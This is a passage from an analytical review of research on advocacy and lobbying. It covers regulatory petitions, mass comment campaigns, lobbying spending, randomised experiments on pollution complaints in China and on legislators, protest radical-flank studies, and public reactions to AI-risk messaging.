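Interest groups can also try to put new questions on an agency's agenda by petitioning it to issue, amend or repeal a rule, as anyone with an interest may do. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) traced every such petition to three non-environmental agencies from 2000 to early 2016. Business interests took part more than public interest groups and individuals did, and by some measures they succeeded more often. Yet Walters found "little evidence of full-on regulatory capture". The agencies largely ignored ambitious petitions, especially those that might have helped the petitioner shut out competitors. Most successful business petitions asked for technical changes, such as relief from a particular requirement or an update to an obsolete one.

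Even-handed caution of this kind can still favour industry. Petitions from outside business almost always ask for additional regulation, while many business petitions ask for small adjustments to existing rules. An agency that grants small requests and refuses large ones will therefore give more to business, and will disappoint campaigners who want it to take on a new problem. Petitions have occasionally led agencies to take on new problems. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily in refusing a petition to regulate carbon dioxide from cars, and legal scholars urged environmental groups to file many more. Walters concludes, however, that petitions rarely lead to major change.

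Making agencies more open does not necessarily help campaigners either. Woods (2016) compared American states in *By empowering industry interests*. States differ in how much notice agencies must give and in whether citizens may comment in person, comment in writing or petition for changes. Industry's environmental compliance costs were lower in states where environmental agencies had to be more open, regardless of whether environmental or industry groups were stronger.

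In many states, governors, legislators or other political officials can also review environmental rules. Greater access to these reviewers was associated with higher compliance costs where the environmental movement was stronger and with lower costs where manufacturers' groups were stronger. Elected politicians seem to have responded to whichever side was better organised, which on average was industry.

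Compliance costs measure how strict regulation is, not how good it is. Industry comments might reduce these costs by weakening protection or by showing the agency a cheaper way to achieve the same protection, and Woods's figures do not show which happened. States that were already friendlier to business may also have been more likely to adopt open procedures. An obvious reading of the figures is that open procedures help groups that can afford to take part. If that is right, it is a warning for tripartism, since a right to take part is worth little to a group that lacks the staff to use it.

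### Mass comment campaigns

Campaign groups that cannot match industry's experts can still mobilise large numbers of people. Between 2005 and 2020, 161 federal agencies received more than 58 million comments on the 44,774 rulemakings in Judge-Lord's full dataset. Agencies tend to insist that the number of comments does not matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has said that it is legally required to decide on the facts and the law, however many people write in.

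Steven Balla and colleagues (2020) studied 1,049 batches of form letters on 22 EPA rules. The agency was more likely to refer to detailed comments than to form letters, and its changes to the rules matched the detailed comments better. Judge-Lord objects that this is the wrong comparison, because the same organisation often sends both. For example, the Sierra Club's lawyers write a technical comment while its digital team collects signatures in support. A fairer test is whether coalitions with a campaign do better than coalitions without one.

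Public campaigns do not seem to help coalitions influence rules. In one of Judge-Lord's models, public interest coalitions that ran a campaign scored about one point lower on the five-point scale than those that didn't. Comparing the same organisations' results with and without a campaign gave a similar gap. The estimates vary between models, and letters from the public seem unlikely to do this much harm. Groups probably run campaigns when they already expect to lose, or to recruit members. Officials may also anticipate a campaign and adjust the draft in advance, an effect the study would miss.

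Two EPA rules illustrate the result. For the 2015 rule on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, 15 environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments and got some of the changes they wanted. For an earlier rule on fine particles in the air, three environmental organisations ran no mass campaign and faced a coalition of 129 opponents. The EPA adopted the change the three organisations supported but allowed states to delay it. Both environmental coalitions received the same score. Industry sometimes uses mass comment campaigns too. Payday lenders and their allies gathered more than a million comments against a rule on their loans, and got a milder rule but did not stop it.

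Mass comments may work indirectly, by changing what legislators do. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission expected the telemarketing industry's allies in Congress to kill their plan for a "Do Not Call" list. Then thousands of people, encouraged by consumer groups, wrote to support it. The officials told Judge-Lord that this response "scared off" the members of Congress the industry was relying on, and Congress wrote the commission's authority into law the next year. But industries can also put pressure on an agency through Congress. When the commission proposed rules for funeral homes and used-car sales, undertakers and car dealers in members' districts persuaded Congress to make the commission back down.

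Statistical evidence for this route is weaker than the stories about it. Rules that attract more mass comments also attract more comments from members of Congress, but the correlation is modest (0.24), and both may follow public interest in the rule. Judge-Lord writes in the abstract that coalitions do better when they mobilise more legislators, but in the model that tests this, each supportive legislator is associated with a gain of only 0.008 points (standard error 0.023), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

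### Whether money decides outcomes

Companies spend far more than their critics on lobbying. According to Daubanes and Rochet, US companies spent more than $36 billion on it from 2002 to 2014, while US-based NGOs spent $2.3 billion, a ratio of about 16 to 1. Both totals are in 2014 dollars and come from lobbying disclosures. The NGO figure covers all nonprofit organisations and includes spending on issues where NGOs commonly oppose industry, such as the environment, human rights and gun control.

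The ratio covers only inside lobbying. It leaves out lawsuits, protests and critical reports, on which adversarial groups may spend much of their money, as well as a good deal of corporate spending. The Intercept's *Business Group Spending on Lobbying in Washington Is at Least Double What's Publicly Reported* (2019) reports that trade associations spend much more than they disclose. *The Climate Lobby* (Brulle, 2018) puts direct lobbying of Congress at $3–4 billion a year and indirect lobbying at about another $4 billion.

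The imbalance on climate change is similarly large. DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Industry Outspent Environmentalists and Renewables by 10:1 on Climate Lobbying* (2018) summarises Brulle's finding that lobbyists spent more than $2 billion on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016. Sectors that produce or use fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. Electric utilities spent the most. But sector totals don't show what each company wanted. For example, a utility with many nuclear plants might gain from a carbon price that would hurt one with many coal plants.

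Money is a poor guide to who wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. This need not contradict the spending totals, because companies often lobby against one another and spend much of their money on issues that no NGO has taken up. Wealthy and poor organisations are also often on the same side.

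The side defending existing policy therefore usually wins, which helps industry where that policy reflects its past victories and hurts it where the law is strict. The study also started from issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it could not include questions that industry had kept off the agenda.

A change of government can matter more than lobbying. According to the political science site Good Authority, business interests were in a much better position in 2002, under George W. Bush, than in 2000, under Bill Clinton. The Bush administration relaxed rules on mine waste and overturned standards meant to reduce workplace injuries, as business coalitions had wanted. Their lobbying may have helped, but the same lobbying had not achieved this under Clinton.

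In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall (2015) studied 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010, and found that business groups were less successful than citizen groups. Many of the proposals would have tightened regulation, so business was defending the status quo against the Commission and often against the European Parliament as well. Business did better on proposals that aroused little conflict. As in the American studies, any concessions business won before the Commission published a proposal would not be counted as successes.

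The Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when policy historians attribute a significant American policy change to interest groups, they often name advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although business groups are much more numerous. One reason may be that historians can trace a public campaign more easily than a private conversation. It is also plausible that advocates do best on major, visible laws, while business does best on the detailed rules that implement them. If so, an advocacy group that wins a law and then moves on could lose much of what it gained.

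### When advocacy groups are the insiders

Some critics think that campaigners now capture agencies more often than industry does. *Dear RegBlog*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, makes this case against the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with annual revenues of $130 million. President Obama appointed many NRDC officials to the EPA, and the *New York Times* reported that three of the group's lobbyists wrote the blueprint for his main climate rule. *Dear RegBlog* admits that there is "no empirical data" on whether advocacy groups capture agencies more often than industry does.

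These facts are evidence of access and probably of influence, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires a departure from the public interest. As evidence of such a departure, the Institute cites the EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which it says cost $10 billion a year to protect a hypothetical group of pregnant women who eat large amounts of fish from the most polluted waters. The EPA estimated in 2011 that the benefits were worth $37–90 billion a year, almost all from incidental reductions in fine particles and only a few million dollars from reductions in mercury. Whether the rule is evidence of capture therefore depends largely on whether those incidental benefits should count. This is a dispute about regulatory quality, which can't be resolved by counting lobbying victories.

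The Institute also complains of "sue and settle". Congress often gives the EPA a deadline for issuing a rule and allows citizens to sue if the agency misses it. A missed deadline is hard to defend, so the EPA usually has good reason to settle by promising a new date, which a court can then enforce. Critics suspect that friendly officials welcome such lawsuits. A settlement lets them commit the agency to an advocacy group's priorities without consulting industry, and it can bind the next administration too.

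The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these deadline suits in 2014. Of the 32 major rules that the EPA issued between mid-2008 and mid-2013, nine followed settlements of such suits. The settlements set timetables but not the content of the rules, and the EPA still had to publish proposals and take comments. This is evidence against the claim that advocacy groups use settlements to write rules. It is weaker evidence against the complaint that the suits distort the EPA's priorities, because staff who must finish one rule by a court's deadline have less time for others.

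Industry can use litigation and a sympathetic agency in much the same way. In 2015 the EPA issued a rule on the storage of coal ash after a disastrous spill in Tennessee. Walters recounts that after the 2016 election, a consortium of electric utilities petitioned the EPA to reconsider the rule and to ask for a pause in the litigation over it. The agency granted the petition four months later and said it would ask the court to wait while it revised the rule. By July 2018 it had relaxed some of the requirements, a change estimated to save industry $28–31 million a year, and this time environmental groups felt betrayed.

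## Field experiments on regulators, firms and legislators

Experiments can show the effects of advocacy more reliably than records of past lobbying can. If researchers choose at random which polluters receive complaints, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so any later difference between them is probably due to the complaints. Many experiments on advocacy measure public opinion, but a few have tested its effects on the officials and companies that campaigners want to influence.

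### Complaints about polluters in China

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on all 24,620 industrial plants whose emissions the Chinese government monitors continuously. These plants produce more than 75% of China's industrial emissions. Public websites show each plant's hourly readings beside its legal limits, so regulators and citizens can see when a plant exceeds them. About a third of the firms exceeded their limits in 2019.

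Local environmental bureaus knew about these violations but had reasons to be lenient. Officials told the researchers that local politicians pressed them not to harm production or jobs. But the officials also feared unrest over pollution, because a protest could end their careers. A bureau can impose a large penalty only after an inspection, a warning and a second inspection a month later, so a reluctant bureau has several chances to let a violation pass.

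The researchers assigned one-seventh of the firms to a control group, five-sevenths to private appeals and one-seventh to public appeals. From May to December 2020, they checked the readings daily for violations. Graduate students who did not know which group a firm belonged to removed false alarms, such as faulty readings from idle plants. This left 5,366 violations by 2,363 firms. If a violating firm was in an appeal group, a volunteer from one of three environmental organisations complained, at most once a week about the same firm. The volunteers filed 2,941 appeals.

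Private appeals went to the bureau by direct message, website form or hotline, or to the firm by phone. Public appeals were posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, that tagged the bureau's account. All the appeals used essentially the same wording. Regulators already had the pollution readings, so they learned from the appeals only that somebody had noticed the pollution and objected. The experiment therefore tests the effect of pressure without new evidence, an effect that the formal models of rival investigators leave out.

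On an average day, 0.94% of firms in the control group broke a limit. Public appeals reduced this rate by about 62% and private appeals by about 24%. Public appeals also reduced the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in firms' emissions by 12.2%, and average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution, by 3.7%. Private appeals reduced both by amounts small enough to be due to chance. The volunteers' choice of private channel made no detectable difference, and neither did contacting the firm as well as the bureau.

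Almost all of the improvement came from firms that had broken the limits in the weeks before the experiment. Their pollution often fell below 40% of the legal limit, rather than to just under it. This fits what the researchers saw when they accompanied inspectors, which was that most large polluters already owned the equipment they needed and sometimes switched it off to save energy.

These estimates come from a regression that compares how each group's violations changed after the experiment began, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for events that affected all firms on the same day. In *Evaluation 1 of "Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?"*, a review of the working paper for The Unjournal, Kubinec and Reinstein (2023) cite research on the problems such regressions can have when subjects enter treatment at different times. The main estimates largely avoid these problems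 because they compare firms by the group the lottery put them in and use one starting date for everyone. An estimate of how one appeal changes one violator's behaviour would be more vulnerable, because each appeal followed a violation and firms therefore received their first appeals at different times.

### Why publicity worked

For a random half of the public posts, the researchers paid a marketing company to add likes and shares from accounts it operated. These posts averaged about 10.6 likes and shares, compared with 0.7 for the others. Bureaus replied to 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about 6 percentage points higher. Replies to promoted posts were also about twice as long on average and over 60% more likely to document an inspection.

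Regulators in China worked harder in response to about ten expressions of concern that the researchers had bought. The extra effort was directed at real offenders because the researchers had verified each violation first. But such pressure might work even when the complaint is wrong, as in the Brent Spar case, and a company could buy the same attention for a baseless complaint about a competitor.

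Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public appeals shifted regulators' attention from economic growth to avoiding unrest. They found that bureau chiefs in the last three years of a five-year term, who were closer to a possible promotion, responded more to public appeals than chiefs in their first two years. This evidence is only suggestive because the chiefs' terms were not randomly assigned. The public posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints, so regulators seem to have reacted to what the public might do. In some private messages, volunteers threatened to go to higher officials or newspapers, but these threats had no clear effect.

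### Whether pollution moved elsewhere

Inspectors who pursue one factory have less time for others, so complaints might only shift pollution from some firms to others. To test this, the researchers assigned 95% of firms to appeal groups in some cities and 70% in others. Control firms broke the limits about equally often in both sets of cities. Firms in the appeal groups had 20% fewer violations in the 95% cities than in the 70% cities, and separate government monitors measured about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the air there. Both differences are only marginally significant, but displacement probably did not cancel out the gains.

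Every city in the experiment had some appeals, and about five in six firms in the appeal groups were assigned private ones. This makes it harder to predict what would happen if every violation drew a public post, since a bureau that reacts to ten likes because they are unusual might ignore them once every complaint has them.

Lawsuits could displace public enforcement in a different way. Some American environmental laws let citizens sue polluters, and an agency that expects them to sue may leave those cases alone. Total enforcement would then rise by less than the number of private lawsuits. The Chinese experiment cannot show how large this effect is, because its volunteers could only ask others to act.

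The experiment also does not fully establish that the benefits of stricter enforcement exceeded its costs. An appeal took a volunteer less than five minutes, and Buntaine and colleagues estimate that appealing publicly against every violation in China would cost about 170,000 yuan in labour, excluding the cost of finding the violations. If firms responded as they did in the experiment, the pollution avoided each year would be worth at least 360 million yuan at the rates China charges polluters. But the researchers could not obtain data on what firms spent to comply, so the net benefit is unknown. The case for a net benefit is still fairly good, because China's rates probably understate the harm from pollution and the firms already owned the equipment needed to comply.

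The volunteers were also less adversarial than most Western campaigners. They used channels approved by the central government and asked local officials to enforce national standards. *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China* (Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt, 2021) similarly attributes a fall in water pollution to citizens' support for government action. Officials who don't face elections may take online anger unusually seriously because they have few other signs of discontent. VoxChina's *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution* notes that most earlier research on this kind of participation took place where leaders are elected. Complaints might carry more weight there because the people complaining can vote, or less because public criticism is routine.

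### Campaigns timed around shareholder meetings

Campaigners can also bypass regulators and pressure companies directly, as opponents of genetically modified food did. Fioretti and colleagues studied about 2,500 campaigns by international NGOs against American companies. The campaigns were not randomly assigned, so they used the timing of annual general meetings to distinguish campaigning for publicity from campaigning for influence. Each company holds its meeting at roughly the same time every year. Press attention peaks at the meeting, but shareholders have cast most of their votes by then. An NGO that wants attention should therefore campaign at the meeting, while one that wants to change votes should campaign earlier.

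NGOs were five to six times more likely to launch campaigns in the week of a company's shareholder meeting than at other times. These campaigns increased news coverage, online searches and donations, but had little effect on that year's shareholder proposals or the company's environmental and social performance. Campaigns launched before the meeting increased support for environmental and social proposals and made them more likely to pass. The companies' environmental and social scores also later improved.

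Newer NGOs tended to campaign at the meeting and more established ones earlier, so the early campaigns might have succeeded because the groups running them were more experienced or chose easier targets. Fioretti and colleagues found no systematic change in the observable characteristics of the companies NGOs targeted as the NGOs gained experience. They also studied the Fashion Transparency Index, which campaigners publish around the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory disaster. The anniversary falls well before some companies' meetings and close to others', for reasons unrelated to the campaign. The estimated effects were similar in direction and size to those in the full sample, which makes it more likely that timing itself matters, at least for fashion companies.

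Early campaigns worked best at companies whose ownership was neither very concentrated nor very scattered. Fioretti and colleagues infer that NGOs help shareholders coordinate as well as inform them. A dominant owner doesn't need that help, and thousands of tiny shareholders may each leave the effort to others, as Olson described.

The contrast between publicity and influence may partly reflect timing. A campaign on the day of the shareholder meeting could hardly change votes already cast, but it did make shareholders more likely to file a related proposal for the next meeting, so publicity may help produce influence later. Timing may also explain why publicity had an immediate effect in China, where the officials who saw the posts could still decide whether to inspect. The company scores in the American study are ratings, which can improve without an equal reduction in harm.

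### Messages to legislators

Two experiments by the communication researcher Daniel Bergan suggest that a few constituents can change how state legislators vote. In New Hampshire, emails raised legislators' support for smoke-free legislation by about 20 percentage points (MSUToday, 2023), though each legislator received only about three. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, such a large effect from so few emails is less surprising because each legislator there represents only about 3,000 people.

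*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes the second experiment. In 2011 a Michigan coalition was campaigning for a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive either no calls or 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who supported it to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11–12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls had no detectable additional effect.

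Bergan warns that bullying was a fairly obscure issue on which the parties had no clear positions, and expects smaller effects on prominent or polarizing issues. Email may also have become less persuasive as it became easier to send in bulk, because a full inbox is no longer evidence that many people cared enough to make an effort. In Healy's *Study* (2017), a radio report, the political scientist John Cluverius says that emails to state legislators often don't work.

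*Writing Your Representatives* nevertheless uses Bergan's results to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The estimate for Congress comes mainly from scaling up the state results by population and then doubling them because Congress gets more attention. Its 90% interval runs from 810,000 to 17 million, and even that range assumes that a method tested on two state campaigns works much the same way in Washington.

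Professional persuasion has a weaker record. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators factual information about pending bills or budget items, and the researchers recorded whether the legislators publicly supported those measures. In the first experiment, a legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. The ranges in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

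| Who gave the information | Sign of support | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen advocate for veterans, 2016 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
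| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Head of a college association, 2018 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The first three estimates for lobbyists are precise enough to rule out effects as large as Bergan's, although cosponsoring and tweeting are different from voting. In the college lobbyist's two experiments, every legislator received a request to tweet and only some also received a page of research, so those experiments test only the effect of adding the research.

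Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist, but the table supports this only weakly. Much of the staffer's apparent advantage arose because the lottery happened to assign the staffer more of the popular bills, and after adjustment for this, the effect could be zero. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier provides better support. In that experiment, information raised cosponsorship by about 5 points.

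Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe suggest that the messenger and the setting matter. Alan Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not win votes, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Christian Grose and colleagues found that taking legislators' staff to dinner to lobby them increased the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying staff in the capitol had no such effect.

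Campaign donations can also help people get meetings with legislators. Scholars Strategy Network describes an experiment in which a political group sought meetings with 191 members of Congress about an environmental bill. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns, but only some of the offices learned this. In *Congressional Officials Grant Access to Individuals Because They Have Contributed to Campaigns*, Kalla and Broockman found that knowing about the donations made officials more willing to meet, but they did not measure any effect on votes.

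### From enforcing a rule to writing one

Conditions in the Chinese experiment were unusually favourable to advocates. The law already set a limit, meters recorded each breach, and the regulator had the power to punish it. A government writing the first rules for a new technology has to decide what to measure and how much risk to allow, often without good evidence. Campaigners might then push for a mistaken rule as effectively as for a sound one. The experiment could not test for this, because its volunteers complained only about confirmed violations of existing limits.

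The experiments on legislators come closer to lawmaking, but most of the messages concerned measures whose content was largely settled. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can help draft a bill or keep an issue off the agenda. Most of the measures were also modest and did not divide the parties, and none of the experiments measured how opponents responded. A law that threatens a wealthy industry could provoke a counter-campaign many times larger than the original campaign.

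Random assignment also needs many similar cases. Researchers can divide 24,620 factories into groups, but a country writes its first major law on a technology only once. Researchers could still randomise which legislators receive calls about that law and learn whether the calls changed individual votes. They would not learn how the wider campaign changed the bill's text or the parties' positions, and the experiment would probably end before a court or a new government could overturn the law.

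## Experiments on how the public reacts to protest

Campaigners also try to influence officials indirectly, by changing what voters think. Disruptive protest reliably attracts attention, but people who notice it may dislike it. Several teams have run experiments on whether such protests help or harm the rest of a movement.

### Two opposite predictions

Most movements include groups that disagree about how far to go. A radical flank effect is a change in support for the moderate groups caused by what the radical ones do. The effect could be positive, because a group that organises petitions may look reasonable beside one that smashes windows, or negative, because people may blame the whole movement for the broken windows.

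The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the effect that radical groups have on support for moderate ones. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he found a positive effect in donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. But cause and effect are hard to separate in historical records like these. For example, a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning more attention and support.

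### Radical tactics and radical aims

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the groups. In their first experiment, 1,116 people read about an animal rights organisation. Its aims were either moderate (better conditions on farms and less meat eating) or radical (no human use of animals). Its tactics were either peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins, or blocking traffic and dousing streets and meat trucks in blood and entrails, with some members advocating violence. Each person read one of the four combinations, chosen at random. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate organisation and rated that organisation.

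The second experiment repeated the design with 1,656 people and two climate groups. The radical version of the first group either wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (1–7) | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
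| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to act for it, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.14 standard deviations means that if we randomly picked one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had not, the first would support the moderate group more than the second only about 54% of the time.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. Radical aims reduced the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, and did not reliably increase support for the moderate group in either experiment. These results count against making extreme demands in the hope that modest ones will then look reasonable.

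Radical tactics made the moderate groups more popular but did not change people's views on climate policy or their willingness to eat less meat. Republicans supported the moderate groups less than Democrats did, but the effect of radical tactics did not depend on party.

Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive effect, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other and could easily compare them. The invented groups also had no opponents. A real industry could tell the public that the radicals and the moderates are one organisation, which might cancel the effect or reverse it. Moderate groups could respond by publicly disowning the radicals.

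### Protest that wins attention and loses sympathy

Two of the same researchers had already studied how radical tactics reduce support for the groups that use them. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, with 3,399 participants in all by Psyciencia's count. The experiments covered causes of both left and right, including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways, vandalised property or did other things that seemed harmful or highly disruptive. They saw such actions as immoral and identified less with the people who took them.

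In five of the six experiments, this reaction also reduced people's support for the cause itself, largely regardless of their earlier views of it. The dilemma in the title is that the same actions can put pressure on institutions and draw attention to a movement. A company or an official might give in to stop the disruption, so a protest could succeed while making its organisers less popular.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a milder result. Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults to read about climate protests that were either peaceful or involved blockades and spray paint. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, but the researchers found no evidence of harm to the wider climate movement. They could have missed a modest drop in support for the movement because the samples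 were small.

People's answers differ more by party when they are asked how protests affect them. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans said that disruptive, non-violent protest reduced their support for action on climate change, and 13% said it increased their support. Republicans were more likely to report a reduction (69%) than Democrats (27%). But many Republicans may have had little support to lose, and people who dislike a protest may say that it changed their minds when it didn't.

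### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of the same 1,415 members of the public before and after the campaign. The questions covered climate policies and Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group with more conventional methods.

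The researchers' summary, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, reports that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% before the protests to 52.9% about two weeks later. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more. Both associations were statistically significant.

This study used real groups and a real protest, but it had no comparison group that the protest did not reach. Support for climate policies also rose between the surveys, which is attributed in the summary mostly to coverage of the COP27 climate summit, held at the same time. That coverage might also explain some of the gain for Friends of the Earth, because people who followed climate news closely that month would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to environmental groups in general.

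The study is better evidence against a large backlash. If the protest had badly damaged moderate groups, their support would probably not have risen, though the summit could have hidden a small loss. Earlier surveys around Just Stop Oil protests, described in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, are also evidence against a large backlash, since support for climate policy did not fall.

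### Why the studies disagree

James Ozden, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, argues that experiments make disruption look worse than it is. Researchers show a peaceful march and a blockade to equal numbers of people, but far more people hear about a blockade from newspapers. He thinks a blockade may therefore do more good even if it persuades fewer people per view.

This argument works only if the average effect of hearing about the blockade is positive. Suppose a march wins over 2% of the 100,000 people who hear of it, while a blockade wins over a net 0.5% of 2 million. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the blockade 10,000. If the blockade instead drives away a net 0.5%, the movement loses 10,000 supporters. Researchers have to compare people who saw a disruptive protest with people who saw no protest to tell which case applies.

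Two large experiments have tested how the public reacts to extreme protest, with different results. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment (the researchers published their plan in advance) on 8,001 French adults. Participants saw one of four protests (a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure) or were in a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The more extreme the protest, the larger these reductions were. There was no sign that extreme protests benefited a more moderate group. If the five groups were about equal in size, the experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one Simpson and colleagues found.

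Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from the other experiment, which compared 2,573 adults who had just read one of 100 real British news articles about disruptive environmental protests with 649 who had not. The articles were chosen at random, with more weight on widely read ones.

The share of readers who named the environment as one of the country's top problems was 13 points above the baseline of 13%. Support for three environmental policies was 3 points above the baseline of 47%, but the share who called themselves environmentalists was 5 points below the baseline of 54%. Only the policy result conflicts with the French experiment, and it is fragile because a 3-point gap between groups of these sizes could easily arise by chance. The finding must therefore depend on a more sensitive analysis than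 a simple comparison of percentages.

Familiarity might explain part of the conflict. British readers had known about Just Stop Oil for years, whereas experiments often use an invented group that participants have never heard of. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, suggest that annoyance may dominate at first and fade as people get used to the protests. Social Change Lab reports in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* that disruptive animal rights protests do harm in the short term but that the backlash does not seem to last.

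Mayrhofer and colleagues also tested whether radical flank effects last. They used a language model to rate the attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly holds authorised demonstrations, in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. In the 30 days after heavier coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, attitudes to Fridays for Future became more favourable in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but less favourable in comments on right-leaning sites. Over longer periods these effects disappeared, and the only effect was a negative one in comments on left-leaning sites.

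People who comment on news sites are not typical voters, and the coverage was not randomly assigned. Still, the split between left and right is a reason to doubt that the lack of party differences in Simpson and colleagues' experiments would hold in a real public debate. Participants in those experiments read alone about an invented group, without the reactions from politicians and columnists on their own side that commenters see.

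### AI protests and AI messages

There appears to be no published experiment on how the public reacts to protests about AI. Applying the climate results to AI means assuming that people would react similarly to a less familiar cause.

AI protest groups already face this question. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist linked to the group Stop AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man involved in a later attack had apparently posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Simpson and colleagues' reasoning suggests that such statements could protect moderate groups, but also that opponents would gain by treating the attacker and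 the group as one movement.

Researchers have tested messages about AI more thoroughly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested some critics' complaint that talk of human extinction distracts the public from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about extinction, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none.

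The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after correcting for the number of tests, and a larger experiment the next month did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction.

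Extinction messages look weaker at getting people to act than at raising concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a list of 18 with three on each of six themes, and asked which message in each set was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and those about extinction scored lowest.

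But this method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to sign petitions. Wording also matters a great deal when each theme has three messages, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. An experiment on about 1,200 Americans with a control group found that messages about existential risk increased support for regulating AI. Fearful versions raised perceived risk the most, while hopeful versions increased support for regulation the most.

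The most direct test of action is a preregistered randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran on 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms from AI scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to one another, since the highest is exactly 100, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

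Extinction was the least motivating theme in both the British and American tests. The most motivating theme differed, partly because the American test did not include environmental harm. Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the claim that angers people may be false, as in the Brent Spar boycott.

### Whether AI messages divide the parties

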